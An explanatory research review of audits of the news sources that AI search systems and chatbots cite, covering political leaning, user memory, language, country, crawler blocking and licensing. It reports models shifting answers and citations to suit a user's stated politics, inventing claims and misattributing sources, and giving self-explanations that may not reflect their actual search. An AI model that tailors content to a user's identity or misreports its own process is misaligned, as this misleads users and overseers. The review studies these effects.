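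Hiding the outlet names reduced the models' preference for left and center articles but did not eliminate it, so the models also favored those articles for their content. Telling the models not to favor any outlet barely reduced this preference and sometimes increased it. Smaller models showed little preference for any outlet. None of the 12 models was a search product, and picking one article out of three is simpler than writing an answer from twenty.

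A preference for well-known names is not necessarily political. The *New York Times* has more reporters than most of its conservative rivals, which may justify a model's preference for it. Khan and colleagues don't judge whether the preferences are desirable. But when a model rates the same story differently because only the source label has changed, the difference doesn't reflect the story's quality, and a careful article in a conservative magazine will be rated lower because of where it appeared.

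Crawler blocking fits the evidence less well. The *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC are among the large publishers that block Gemini, and few raters put any of them on the right. Their absence should make Gemini's sources less left-leaning, yet Gemini was the only model further left than Google News. Blocking might help explain the opposite result for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude, because Google News can show the newspapers that these models cite less. It can't explain the lean in Hagar's test, where the models could open every article.

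Licensing doesn't seem to have led OpenAI's models to cite conservative outlets often. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, was one of OpenAI's publishing partners, but neither newspaper was among the 20 outlets the models cited most in Yang's data.

*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* found that right-leaning queries on ordinary search engines returned more left-leaning sources than neutral or left-leaning queries did. One possible reason is that left-leaning outlets publish more articles rebutting right-wing claims, and those articles repeat the wording of the claims. It is unclear whether this carries over to AI search, because the model rewrites the question before searching.

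Yang found that the type of question made little difference. In English conversations, 18.5% of news citations were left-leaning and 2.5% were right-leaning at baseline, and questions about current news did not change either figure significantly. Yang concludes that the lean comes from the systems rather than from what people ask. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because few of the users asked about politics.

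### When the system knows the user's politics

If AI search systems matched sources to each user's politics, an average over all users would hide it. The earlier tests found almost no sign of such matching. The 16 user descriptions that Minici and colleagues tested did not significantly change the political leaning of the cited outlets, even when the researchers pooled all the right-wing descriptions.

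Mochizuki and Noguchi found that neutral, progressive and conservative users got almost the same types of source, with a Cramér's V of 0.06 or less for every model in both countries. When they tested whether a match between the user's ideology and the party in the question made a difference, the highest value was 0.10, for Claude on American parties. But these figures measure types of source, not political leaning. They would not change if a model replaced the *Washington Post* with Fox News for a conservative user, because both count as media.

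Hagar did find an effect in a more recent test. Before each question, the model received one hidden sentence about the user, as it might from a chatbot's memory feature. "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the first three citations 0.125 to the right, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The effect was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol moved the most, by 0.24, but its sources still leaned left on average.

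Telling the models "The user identifies as a Democrat" moved citations 0.035 to the left, which could be chance. Hagar suggests the citations had less room to move because they already leaned left. Saying that the user was a college professor, an occupation that leans strongly Democratic in the United States, or a real estate broker, one that leans strongly Republican, had no significant effect. So the models did not seem to infer a user's politics from their job.

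Hagar's result probably differs from Minici and colleagues' for more than one reason. Hagar's models were over a year newer. They chose about three to seven articles from a set that always included right-leaning ones, while Minici and colleagues' models had to list ten from whatever a live search returned. Hagar also paired every answer with one that used the same articles in the same order but no memory, which makes a small shift easier to detect.

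Explicit preferences had a much larger effect. When the memory included a preference for reading a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three citations. For right-leaning publishers, the rate rose from 8% to 58% with GPT-6 Luna.

A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms moved citations 0.123 to the right, about as much as the user being a Republican. It also raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the misinformation article from 24% to 54%. OpenAI's models never cited those articles. An answer can link to a false claim to correct it, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement.

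These results make it harder to apply audit findings to regular users. Zhang and colleagues switched off ChatGPT's memory to keep their results consistent, as auditors usually should. Someone who has talked to a chatbot about politics for a year may get different sources from those in the audit.

### The leaning of the answer itself

An AI system's answer can lean differently from the sources it cites. An answer about voter ID laws could link only to Reuters and the Associated Press but select the facts that suit one party, or it could link to three left-leaning newspapers and present both sides fairly. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI browsers, which can summarize the page a user is reading, reduce the political bias of news. A count of left-leaning links may therefore overstate how partisan the answer is.

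Grok's answers may lean differently from the sources it cites. Its sources leaned left in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 audit, but its biased answers in a 2026 news test mostly favored the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left in the same test. The comparison between Grok's sources and answers is only suggestive, because the audit and the news test used different questions and judges, and Grok changed between them.

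The text of the answers also seems to change more with the user than the cited sources do. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers studied 16 million AI responses about the 2024 US election and found that the models' answers tended to shift, to varying degrees, when users said things like "I am a Democrat".

Judging whether the text of an answer leans to one side requires separate baselines. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) counts how often search engines and language models mentioned each political camp before the 2024 European and US elections, and compares those counts with press coverage, opinion polls and previous election results. The same answer can look biased or balanced depending on the baseline, because a new party may do well in the polls while having little press coverage and no previous results.

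Sources can still shape what an answer recommends. Miyazaki and Hall studied the voting advice that five AI models gave before Japan's 2026 general election. When users stated left-leaning positions, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions. Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the party's website and newspaper, which are free to read and were among the most-cited sources. The models often treated the newspaper as independent journalism. When users stated no positions, three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party, so the models did not uniformly favor the left.

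## Do the sources change with the language and the country?

In the week before Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election, Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on British and American news outlets, such as *The Economist* and the BBC, to answer questions about the vote. It did so whether the questions were in English, German, Swedish, Traditional Chinese (Taiwan's script) or Simplified Chinese (mainland China's). Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai published this finding in 2025, and Karlstad University summarized it that year in *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News*.

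The sources cited can change with the language of the question, the country the user is in, or the country the question is about. For most people these go together. A farmer in Uttar Pradesh, for example, might ask in Hindi about Indian farm subsidies. An audit has to vary each one separately to find out which matters, but few audits do.

The Copilot test in *The Dark Side of LLM-Powered Chatbots* (Kuai, Brantner and colleagues, 2024) varied only the language. The team worked from one Swedish city with clean browsers and asked about the election in general, the candidates' views on relations with China, the best candidate and the leader in the polls. They collected 200 answers, about ten for each question in each language.

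Copilot preferred British and American outlets in all five languages, but its other sources varied. Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2025) report in *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping* that the sources Copilot used and the way it credited them differed significantly between languages. The university says that Copilot favored professional journalism, but according to the 2024 paper, it often put Wikipedia and institutions' pages ahead of news outlets. Both could be true if news outlets were the largest group of sources but Copilot still passed over many relevant articles.

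Almost 40% of Copilot's citations of professional news outlets credited the wrong source, contained a factual error, or both. In 20% of them, Copilot introduced a factual error by misrepresenting the article.

Almost half of the answers contained factual errors, and those in Traditional Chinese had the most. Copilot did much better in Simplified Chinese, although it refused or deflected more of those questions. It was most accurate in German. Kuai told ISDP (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, that Copilot had also left out key political actors.

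Copilot's answers in Swedish cited few Swedish sources. None of the country's major commercial news outlets appeared, although they had covered the election. Copilot instead cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organizations. The researchers attribute the outlets' absence to their publishers' decision to block AI crawlers. That decision is unrelated to the Swedish language, but a small country has fewer other newsrooms to fill the gap.

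Since every question came from Sweden, the test can't show what a voter in Taipei would have seen. Copilot might have cited Taiwanese newspapers to someone in Taiwan. Microsoft has also changed Copilot a lot since early 2024.

### Hindi questions and English pages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison across languages. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers took articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model turned these into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, in the language of the articles. The researchers put all 2,100 questions to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, with web search switched on. The questions were about details of news events, such as a date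 or a figure, not about policy.

English Wikipedia was the most-cited site overall, and nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. The exception was Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency. On Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of citations, more than any Hindi outlet. On Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet.

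These figures may overstate how dominant English was. Wikipedia is a single site, while dozens of newspapers share the coverage of India, so Wikipedia can come first with a very small share of citations. The leading Indian outlets in the Hindi data were Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%), which together received more than twice as many citations as English Wikipedia. But only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. The share of citations that went to all English-language pages would be a better measure of English's dominance.

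The models were also less accurate in Hindi, answering 79.3% of questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10–12%. The models gave the English figure, and a reader in India who checked the answer against the link would have found a match.

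The Hindi questions in this test were mostly about India, so language and subject changed together. BBC Hindi also runs more local, transport and education stories, on which the models did worse in every language. Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic and found that the difference in topics explained part of the gap but not most of it. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in English, so the Hindi gap was not shared by every language other than English.

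How local the sources were depended on the product. For Hindi questions, Claude cited Aaj Tak 3.7 times a day. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o mini cited Al Jazeera 7.8 times a day, and most of its other citations of outlets in the region were to the Egyptian newspapers *Al-Masry Al-Youm* and *Youm7* and the Arabic service of RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini almost never did. The researchers think this may reflect differences in search quality and in how the companies treat the BBC's crawler blocking. They tested the models through developer access, so the apps may cite a different mix of sources.

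*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) tested the effect of language more cleanly, but on shopping questions. It translated 100 English questions about ten types of product, from laptops to camera gear, into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish, and put every version to Google, Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity. It then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sites cited for the English question and for each translation. The systems differed significantly in how stable their sources were across languages. However, someone who asks about washing machines in German probably wants German shops, so a change of sources is less worrying for shopping questions than for a question about NATO.

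### Questions about other countries

AI search systems often cite sources from elsewhere when answering questions about poorer countries. African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* reports on 1,083 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity in answers about ten African countries. The questions were about humanitarian subjects such as conflict, displacement, food shortages and health emergencies. Organizations based in the country concerned received 5.5% of the citations, and United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies received 68.8%. The five most-cited publishers, led by UNICEF, received 40.3%.

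Kenyan organizations received 31 of the 60 local citations, and those in the other nine countries received 29. None of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo went to a Congolese organization. Sudanese organizations also received none, and Somali organizations received one. All the questions were in English, which may explain part of this pattern, since Congolese organizations publish mostly in French and Sudanese ones in Arabic. Kenya also hosts the regional offices of many humanitarian organizations.

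The study had no baseline. UN agencies coordinate much of the relief work in these countries and publish constantly about it, so they would probably dominate an ordinary search too. A question about Kenyan tax policy might bring up far more Kenyan sources. The links also don't show where the UN pages got their information. A UNICEF report on malnutrition in Chad may use figures from the health ministry or local clinics, which the answer would not credit. African Arguments could not capture every citation on some of the platforms, but the complete data for ChatGPT showed much the same split (7.2% local and 70.9% multilateral).

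For *ChatGPT as journalistic gatekeeper*, Hossain and Ekdale (2026) asked ChatGPT every day for 60 days to summarize the latest political news in the United States and in Bangladesh. ChatGPT relied most on wire services and Wikipedia, and clearly favored American over Bangladeshi sources.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to explain why it chose its sources. It listed relevance, recency, breadth, credibility and cross-verification for both countries, but mentioned balancing global and local sources only for Bangladesh. Hossain and Ekdale conclude that the model treats Bangladeshi outlets as less accessible, less credible and more in need of outside context. The explanations are weaker evidence than the links, because they are also generated text and may not describe what the search step did.

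Rich, English-speaking countries don't always get local sources either. Li and Sinnamon tested AI systems in 2023 with searches that were popular in Canada, and US commercial and news sites dominated the sources, according to Yang. The results were somewhat better in a later Canadian audit, *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), where 52% of responses had at least one Canadian link, but the two audits asked different kinds of question.

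The pattern in Germany is the opposite of Taiwan's. The think tank Agora asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews for current news on domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration, according to the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs. It collected 4,811 citations from 675 prompts. Every system cited a German outlet most often. For AI Overviews and Perplexity, it was Tagesschau, the news service of the public broadcaster ARD. For Claude it was the news site of the public broadcaster ZDF, for Gemini public radio's Deutschlandfunk, and for ChatGPT *Die Welt*. The agency notes that public broadcasters' pages are free to read, which makes them easier for AI systems to use.

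In the Copilot test, by contrast, questions in German brought up British and American outlets. The most likely reason is that German newsrooms publish much more on German politics than on a Taiwanese election. If so, the language of the question matters less than how much has been written about the subject in that language. But the comparison is rough, because the two tests were run years apart on different products.

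*The News with ChatGPT* (Jaidka and Furniturewala, 2025) covers more countries than any of these other studies of political sources. It compares Google News with an AI search tool in 11 countries, using the 592,008 articles that the two returned. The researchers built the AI tool by connecting GPT-4o to a news API, a service that supplies articles to software. This gave them more control over the search than ChatGPT would have, but the results describe their tool and not a product that voters in those countries used.

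The tool returned significantly less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News. Yang adds that the quality gap was widest for queries about right-wing parties and for results further down the list. These findings pool the 11 countries, so they don't show whether voters in one country would get worse sources than voters in another. The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, each of whom saw search results in one of four formats. People who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more but were worse at telling true from false information, especially when they used it as a chatbot.

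In Brazil, *Boca de IA* (2026), from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), tracked how AI systems respond to voters who ask whom to vote for. In the first round, in March 2026, 12% of answers pointed to official sources, which ITS Rio defines to include party websites as well as the Superior Electoral Court, and 55% referred to the press or opinion polls. In the second round, in May, those figures rose to 30% and 75%. A new resolution from the electoral court took effect between the two rounds. It may have pushed companies to cite better sources, but they also update their products all the time, and ITS Rio had no comparison country without the rule.

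Answers with citations weren't always accurate. Perplexity gave sources in 92% of its March answers but also had the highest rate of invented claims, at 15%. One of its answers included the false claim that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026.

### The user's own country

Nobody has properly isolated the effect of the user's location. Grossman and colleagues found that moving a search from New Jersey to Texas hardly changed the sources of AI Overviews, but both states are in the same country. A proper test would ask the same question about French pensions, in French, from Paris, Montreal and Dakar. The tools for such a test exist, since *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* used automated browsers and proxy connections to run election searches from five EU countries and the United States.

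| Test | Language of the question | User's country | Country the question is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's election | Five languages | Sweden throughout | Taiwan throughout |
| BBC news questions | Six languages | Not tested | Changed with the language |
| American and Japanese parties | English and Japanese | Not tested | Changed with the language |
| African crises | English throughout | Not tested | Ten countries |
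| Consumer products | Six languages | Not tested | None |

Some comparisons in the table are hard to interpret. GPT-5 relied on party websites more for Japanese parties than for American ones, but Mochizuki and Noguchi asked about the Japanese parties in Japanese and the American ones in English. The difference could come from the language, the parties or how each country's parties run their sites.

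The user's country affects which products are available. According to Aral and colleagues, AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, but not in France, Turkey, China or Cuba. In 2025, a French voter therefore had to go to a chatbot for the kind of answer that Google showed automatically to voters in most other countries. People in China use other companies' products, such as Baidu's AI overviews. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* compared the two companies using the same search questions, because the language and the product would otherwise change together.

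### Where the differences arise

Four steps in the process could steer an answer towards foreign sources, and the audits usually can't say which one did.

A model that receives a question in Hindi can write its search queries in English. If someone asks in Hindi whether free school meals keep children in class, and the model searches for "midday meal scheme attendance study", it will find English-language papers and newspapers but not a Hindi newspaper's report from a village school. Suzgun and colleagues think something like this happens, although they infer it from the citations. Two figures support this inference. In 38.8% of the errors, the search found nothing relevant, and in another 32.7% it found a source on the right topic with different details. When the models found a correct source, they nearly always read it correctly.

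The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to the size of its web. Hindi has several times as many speakers as Turkish, yet the models did much better in Turkish. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines index pages in Devanagari, the Hindi script, less well and struggle with different spellings of Hindi names. A language can therefore have plenty of pages that a search engine doesn't find.

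The amount of material on a subject also seems to affect chatbots' answers. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts score eight chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries, in English and local languages. Answers about the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged more than 4.10 out of 5, while those about Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico averaged 3.88 or less. The researchers link these differences to how much has been written about each country and how visible it is.

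Egypt's place in the top group shows that chatbots can give detailed answers about a country that is neither rich nor democratic. Human rights groups and the foreign press have documented the treatment of gay and transgender Egyptians for decades, and several chatbots described police raids and online entrapment in detail. On West Papua, a region of Indonesia with a long-running independence movement, answers tended to mention "long-standing tensions" without the specific allegations in local reporting. The difference in scores is modest, and the experts rated the text, not the sources. But Egypt's case suggests that answers about a repressive country can depend heavily on what outside organizations have chosen to document.

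In a small language, the presence or absence of one publisher can change the overall mix of sources. Einarsson and colleagues found that RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, was missing from one of their two runs. The outlets that their expert reviewers most often flagged had right-leaning, nationalist audiences and were seen by the public as less independent.

Sending the user's location with the query did little to help local outlets in the Copilot test. A Swedish internet address brought up none of Sweden's major commercial newspapers, because they had blocked Copilot. Search engines favor nearby pages, so location should help local outlets, but it can only change the order of pages that the system is able to use.

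Researchers can test whether a model favors pages in certain languages among those it receives by giving it the same documents in different languages. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) did this for 48 combinations of model and language, measuring how accurately the model cited the document that supported its answer. When the question was in English, models cited English documents more accurately than documents in other languages.

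For questions in other languages, the preference often switched to the language of the question. In 28 of the 48 combinations, the models cited most accurately when the right document was in that language and the others were in English. This might only be because a document in a different language from the rest is easier to spot. But in 17 of those 28, the second-best result came when every document was in the language of the question, which suggests that the models do favor the user's own language. They also sometimes cited a less relevant document because of its language.

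If models tend to favor pages in the language of the question, their preferences probably don't explain why English Wikipedia came first on Hindi questions. The search step is a likelier cause, because a model can't cite a Hindi article that the search didn't return. This isn't conclusive, because 20 of the 48 combinations showed a different pattern and the experiment did not use commercial search products.

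### Who is missing from the audits

Most audits still ask questions in English about the United States or Britain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search systems developed mainly in the United States, notes that region-specific questions and other languages remain to be tested. Its example is a question about the polling figures of ODS, a Czech party. Checking the sources for such a question requires knowledge of Czech politics.

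*Que tan confiables son los chatbots para verificar afirmaciones politicas* (2026), by the Argentine fact-checking organization Chequeado, examined 106 answers from Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Google's AI search about 14 claims that President Javier Milei made in a speech to Congress on 1 March 2026. It checked both the answers and the sources they cited. Its 19 set-ups varied the product, the timing, the type of user and the wording, but not the language.

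No audit of the sources of political answers seems to cover questions in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Urdu or Tamil, although hundreds of millions of people speak these languages. Indonesian appears only in Dragomir and colleagues' study, which scored the answers rather than their sources. For Arabic, Hindi and African French, the evidence on sources comes from questions about facts in BBC news articles, which are easier to find than most. Suzgun and colleagues expect worse results for less prominent outlets. Evidence on whether accuracy varies by language is also mixed. A European Broadcasting Union study found similar problems in every language and region it covered, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*.

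The audits also leave out migrants and speakers of minority languages, for whom the language, the location and the subject of a question may each favour different sources. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks in Turkish about German rent law could get German government pages, Turkish newspapers or English explainers. The audits don't cover people who write in imperfect English either. Suzgun and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or origins outside the United States, but the experiment did not measure which sources those users were shown.

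## Why are some sources cited and others left out?

An AI search system may leave a source out because of crawler blocking, which affected Swedish newspapers, or search problems, which affected Hindi pages. Licensing deals and the model's tendency to select certain pages from those it receives could also affect which sources the system cites.

Of these four causes, blocking has the best evidence from a real product. After publishers blocked Perplexity, the visits it sent them fell by almost half. Controlled experiments show that models favor some publishers' names over others, but the researchers didn't test the products people use. The effect of the search step is mostly inferred, and there is no good evidence yet that a deal gets a publisher cited more often.

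### Blocking

The BBC is the clearest single case of a source that some AI search systems cite and others leave out. In IPPR's test of British news queries, it was the top news outlet in AI Overviews and Perplexity but did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. The BBC's choices about access can explain this difference, at least for Google, because publishers could opt out of Gemini at the time but not out of AI Overviews alone. A lack of relevant BBC reporting can't explain it, because all four systems received the same queries.

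OpenAI gave the same reason for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT. According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, a spokesperson said the company respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content.

Perplexity is the exception, because the BBC blocks its crawler too and threatened to sue it in June 2025. The security service Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Tobitt reports that Perplexity said it respects robots.txt but works with outside companies that run their own crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements so that they respect the file too. A block in robots.txt is only a request, so it works only if the AI company and its suppliers all comply.

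Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, and all of them block Google-Extended. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, IMDb, Yelp and Tripadvisor also block it and received no citations. If Gemini merely preferred other sources, it would presumably have cited Reuters or Facebook at least occasionally.

Sites that block Google-Extended also appear less often in AI Overviews, which is harder to explain because the block doesn't apply to AI Overviews. The difference remained after Grossman and colleagues accounted for a site's popularity and subject category.

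Paywalls could be one reason. Publishers that block AI systems may also be more likely to charge readers, and a page that shows only its first paragraph gives a model little to use. Google's systems could also treat sites that block AI differently, in ways the company hasn't described. The researchers note that their analysis is descriptive and covers a single point in time, so it can't separate these explanations. Tracking the same sites before and after they start blocking would be a better test.

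Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Perplexity. They used archived robots.txt files to work out which of 8,082 news and media sites blocked each of five AI systems, for each month from January 2022 to December 2025. They counted blocks on crawlers that fetch pages for search and answers, but not on those that only collect training data, though Google-Extended covers both. In their Perplexity data, 2,309 sites blocked the system at some point and 5,427 never did.

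Before the blocks, visits from Perplexity showed no sign of a different trend at the sites that later blocked it. Afterwards, those sites received 46–48% fewer visits from Perplexity than the comparison suggests they would have without the blocks. Three statistical methods gave almost the same estimate. This is not a randomized experiment, because the publishers chose when to block, and some may have introduced a paywall in the same month. Still, it is the strongest evidence about any of the four causes in a product that people use.

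The study measures estimated visits, so citations may have fallen by more or less than half. Visits didn't fall to zero, which fits the BBC's experience with Perplexity.

### What blocking leaves behind

Some kinds of publisher block more than others, according to Zhou and colleagues, who used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of reliability and political leaning. This difference makes blocking matter more for whose voices are heard. The ranges in the table cover ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

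| | Share of all 8,082 sites | Share of the sites that block a given system |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26% | 47–96% |
| Sites rated high or very high for factual reporting | 55% | 85–97% |
| Sites rated center or center-left | 52% | 75–92% |
| Smallest fifth of sites by search traffic | 20% | 0–8% |

The AI systems also differ in how many sites block them. By December 2025, 2,613 sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 Grok. Gemini had the highest total, 2,871, nearly all because of Google-Extended.

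Zhou and colleagues examined the remaining unblocked sites, weighting each by its search traffic in 2022, before the blocking began. As blocking spread, the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable and more right-leaning on average. The sites still open to Gemini hardly changed in reliability or political leaning, but their traffic became more concentrated on a few sites.

Despite these changes in supply, the sites people reached from AI systems in 2025 were more factual on average than those they reached from ordinary search. On a scale from 0 (most factual) to 10 (least), sites reached from AI systems averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, compared with 2.50 for ordinary search. The systems, or the people clicking on their links, must have favored reliable sites enough to outweigh the losses from blocking.

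The effect on political leaning is also mixed. Visits from Claude leaned further left (−0.72 on a scale from −10 to +10) than visits from ordinary search (−0.43). Few sites block Claude, so it can reach most of the center and center-left outlets that block ChatGPT. But access alone can't explain Claude's position, because even fewer sites block Grok, and visits from Grok averaged −0.47.

Blocking could also explain why AI systems send so few people to newspapers. Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits from ordinary search in this sample but 6–13% of those from AI systems. Organizations and foundations, a group that would include many think tanks and campaign groups, received 10.9% of visits from ordinary search and 22–34% from AI systems. Academic journals received 1.7% from ordinary search and 10–16% from AI systems.

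Zhou and colleagues note that this fits with how often newspapers block AI systems. But the 6–13% range includes Claude and Grok, which most newspapers don't block. Something else must also be reducing newspapers' share, perhaps the questions people ask chatbots. Someone who asks Claude to explain carbon taxes may want a research institute's report more than the latest news.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated which publishers gain visits when others block Perplexity, and found that similarity in size mattered most. When the share of a site's similarly sized peers that had blocked Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, the site's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The increase was 17% when the peers were sites of similar reliability and 4% when they were sites of similar political leaning. Nearly all of the gain from size went to the largest sites. These estimates suggest that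 if the *New York Times* blocked Perplexity, its visits would go mostly to other big outlets, with very few going to local papers.

This result is less certain than the fall in visits to the blocking sites themselves. At any given time, the share of peers that have blocked Perplexity is nearly the same for all large sites, so the estimate mostly compares large sites with small ones as blocking spread. If Perplexity sent more and more people to large sites for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly include those visits as displaced by blocking. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the sites' size, reliability and leaning. But this check also breaks any other link between size and growth, so it doesn't rule out the problem.

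Blocking also can't explain how concentrated the visits Perplexity sends to websites have become. Their HHI more than doubled between Perplexity's early days and the end of 2025, while the sites still open to it became only modestly more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cause is what the system selects or what its users click on.

### Licensing deals

The *Guardian*, ChatGPT's top news source in IPPR's test, has a licensing deal with OpenAI, announced in February 2025. According to Press Gazette, OpenAI pays the *Guardian*, and ChatGPT can show credited summaries and extracts from its reporting and archive. Reuters and the *Financial Times*, also among ChatGPT's most-cited news outlets in the test, are OpenAI partners. One might suspect that OpenAI favors the publishers it pays.

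Other results from the same test weaken that suspicion. Google's chatbot, Gemini, cited the *Guardian* almost as often as ChatGPT did, according to IPPR, and a contract with OpenAI can't explain that. The *Sun* belongs to News Corp, another of OpenAI's partners, but hardly appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

The *Guardian* also has no paywall and covers most of the subjects in the test, and the BBC was missing from both ChatGPT and Gemini. Those facts alone could have made the *Guardian* the top outlet in both systems.

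In reply to IPPR, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources" when it searches the web, and that OpenAI is the only major AI company with partnerships with leading British publishers. In the remarks that City AM quotes, the spokesperson did not say whether ChatGPT ranks partners higher than other publishers.

Even a strong correlation between deals and citations would be hard to interpret, because AI companies don't choose their partners at random. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford University, reports that OpenAI seems to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Large publishers would get many citations even without a deal. The pattern isn't strict, since OpenAI has more than one partner in Britain, but it would still bias the comparison.

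A deal can also raise a publisher's citations without any favoritism, simply because it gives the AI company access. Publishers that sign deals normally let the company read their pages, while those that sue usually block it. If ChatGPT cites the *Guardian* often and the BBC never, the deal may matter only because it lets ChatGPT read the *Guardian*. In that case, a newspaper with no deal and no block should be cited just as often. Southern reported data on OpenAI's index that suggest this, since they showed no difference between licensed and unlicensed sites, but the data cover only the search step.

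One could test whether licensing deals affect citations the way Zhou and colleagues tested blocking, by comparing the *Guardian*'s share of ChatGPT's citations before and after February 2025 with its share in systems whose owners had no deal with it at the time. IPPR tested only after the deal, in October and November 2025, so it has no earlier figures to compare. It raised the question of how financial relationships shape AI answers and warned that, if licensed publishers appear more prominently, small and local outlets could be shut out because they are less likely to get deals.

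### The search step

Mochizuki and Noguchi tried to measure how much the search step determines the final mix of sources before the model chooses any. AI companies don't disclose the search results their models receive, so the researchers used Brave's top ten results as a stand-in. They then compared the share of those results that led to a party's own website with the share of the model's citations that did.

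The table gives the average gap between those two shares in percentage points, with their correlation in brackets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two shares rise and fall together perfectly.

| Questions about | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| US ruling party (Republicans) | 0.3 (0.80) | 22.4 (0.31) |
| Other US parties | 15.8 (0.64) | 38.6 (0.21) |
| Japanese ruling parties | 27.1 (0.60) | 49.6 (0.45) |
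| Japanese opposition parties | 27.0 (0.50) | 45.0 (0.31) |

Claude's citations matched the search results almost exactly on questions about the Republicans. GPT-5's citations differed from the search results on every kind of question. Gemini was closer to Claude, with an average gap between citations and search results of about 12 points in the United States and 22 in Japan.

Mochizuki and Noguchi also found that party websites were already scarce in the search results for Claude and Gemini. They suggest that these models write queries that fail to find such pages, and therefore consider the search step a more important factor than the models' preferences.

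The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Party sites made up only 0.9% of Claude's citations on the Republicans. If they were also nearly absent from the search results, the two shares would be close however Claude selected its sources. The result does suggest that Claude had few Republican pages to choose from. But on Japanese parties, where the search results contained more party pages, the two shares differed by 27 points.

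The choice of Brave also affects the comparison between the models. Claude was searching through Brave as of March 2026, according to the FDD memo described earlier, while ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own indexes and several outside providers. Brave's results are therefore probably a good approximation of what Claude received but a poor one for GPT-5. GPT-5 may have chosen differently from similar results, or it may have received quite different results.

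GPT-5's gaps also seem to have run in opposite directions. On the smaller US parties and the Democrats, party sites made up 86.8% of its citations, so their share of the search results can't have been much higher and must usually have been lower. On the Republicans, party sites made up only 10.3% of its citations, so an average gap of 22.4 points is possible only if their share of the search results was often higher. That would fit the possibility, raised earlier, that GPT-5 cited government pages in place of the party's own.

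An outside auditor can't fully separate the effect of the search step from the model's choice of sources, but researchers can hold the search step fixed. When Hagar gave six models the same articles, the models' citations still leaned left to different degrees, so those differences must have come from the models.

### The model's preference for certain publishers

In their news test, Khan and colleagues showed that changing only the outlet's name can change which story a model picks. They also gave the same 12 models pairs of invented news stories that had the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards.

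The larger models strongly preferred particular outlets and largely agreed on which ones. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text to test whether this was because some outlets' names appear more often near the phrase "journalistic standards." They found that this didn't explain the preferences. Fox News appeared near the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high.

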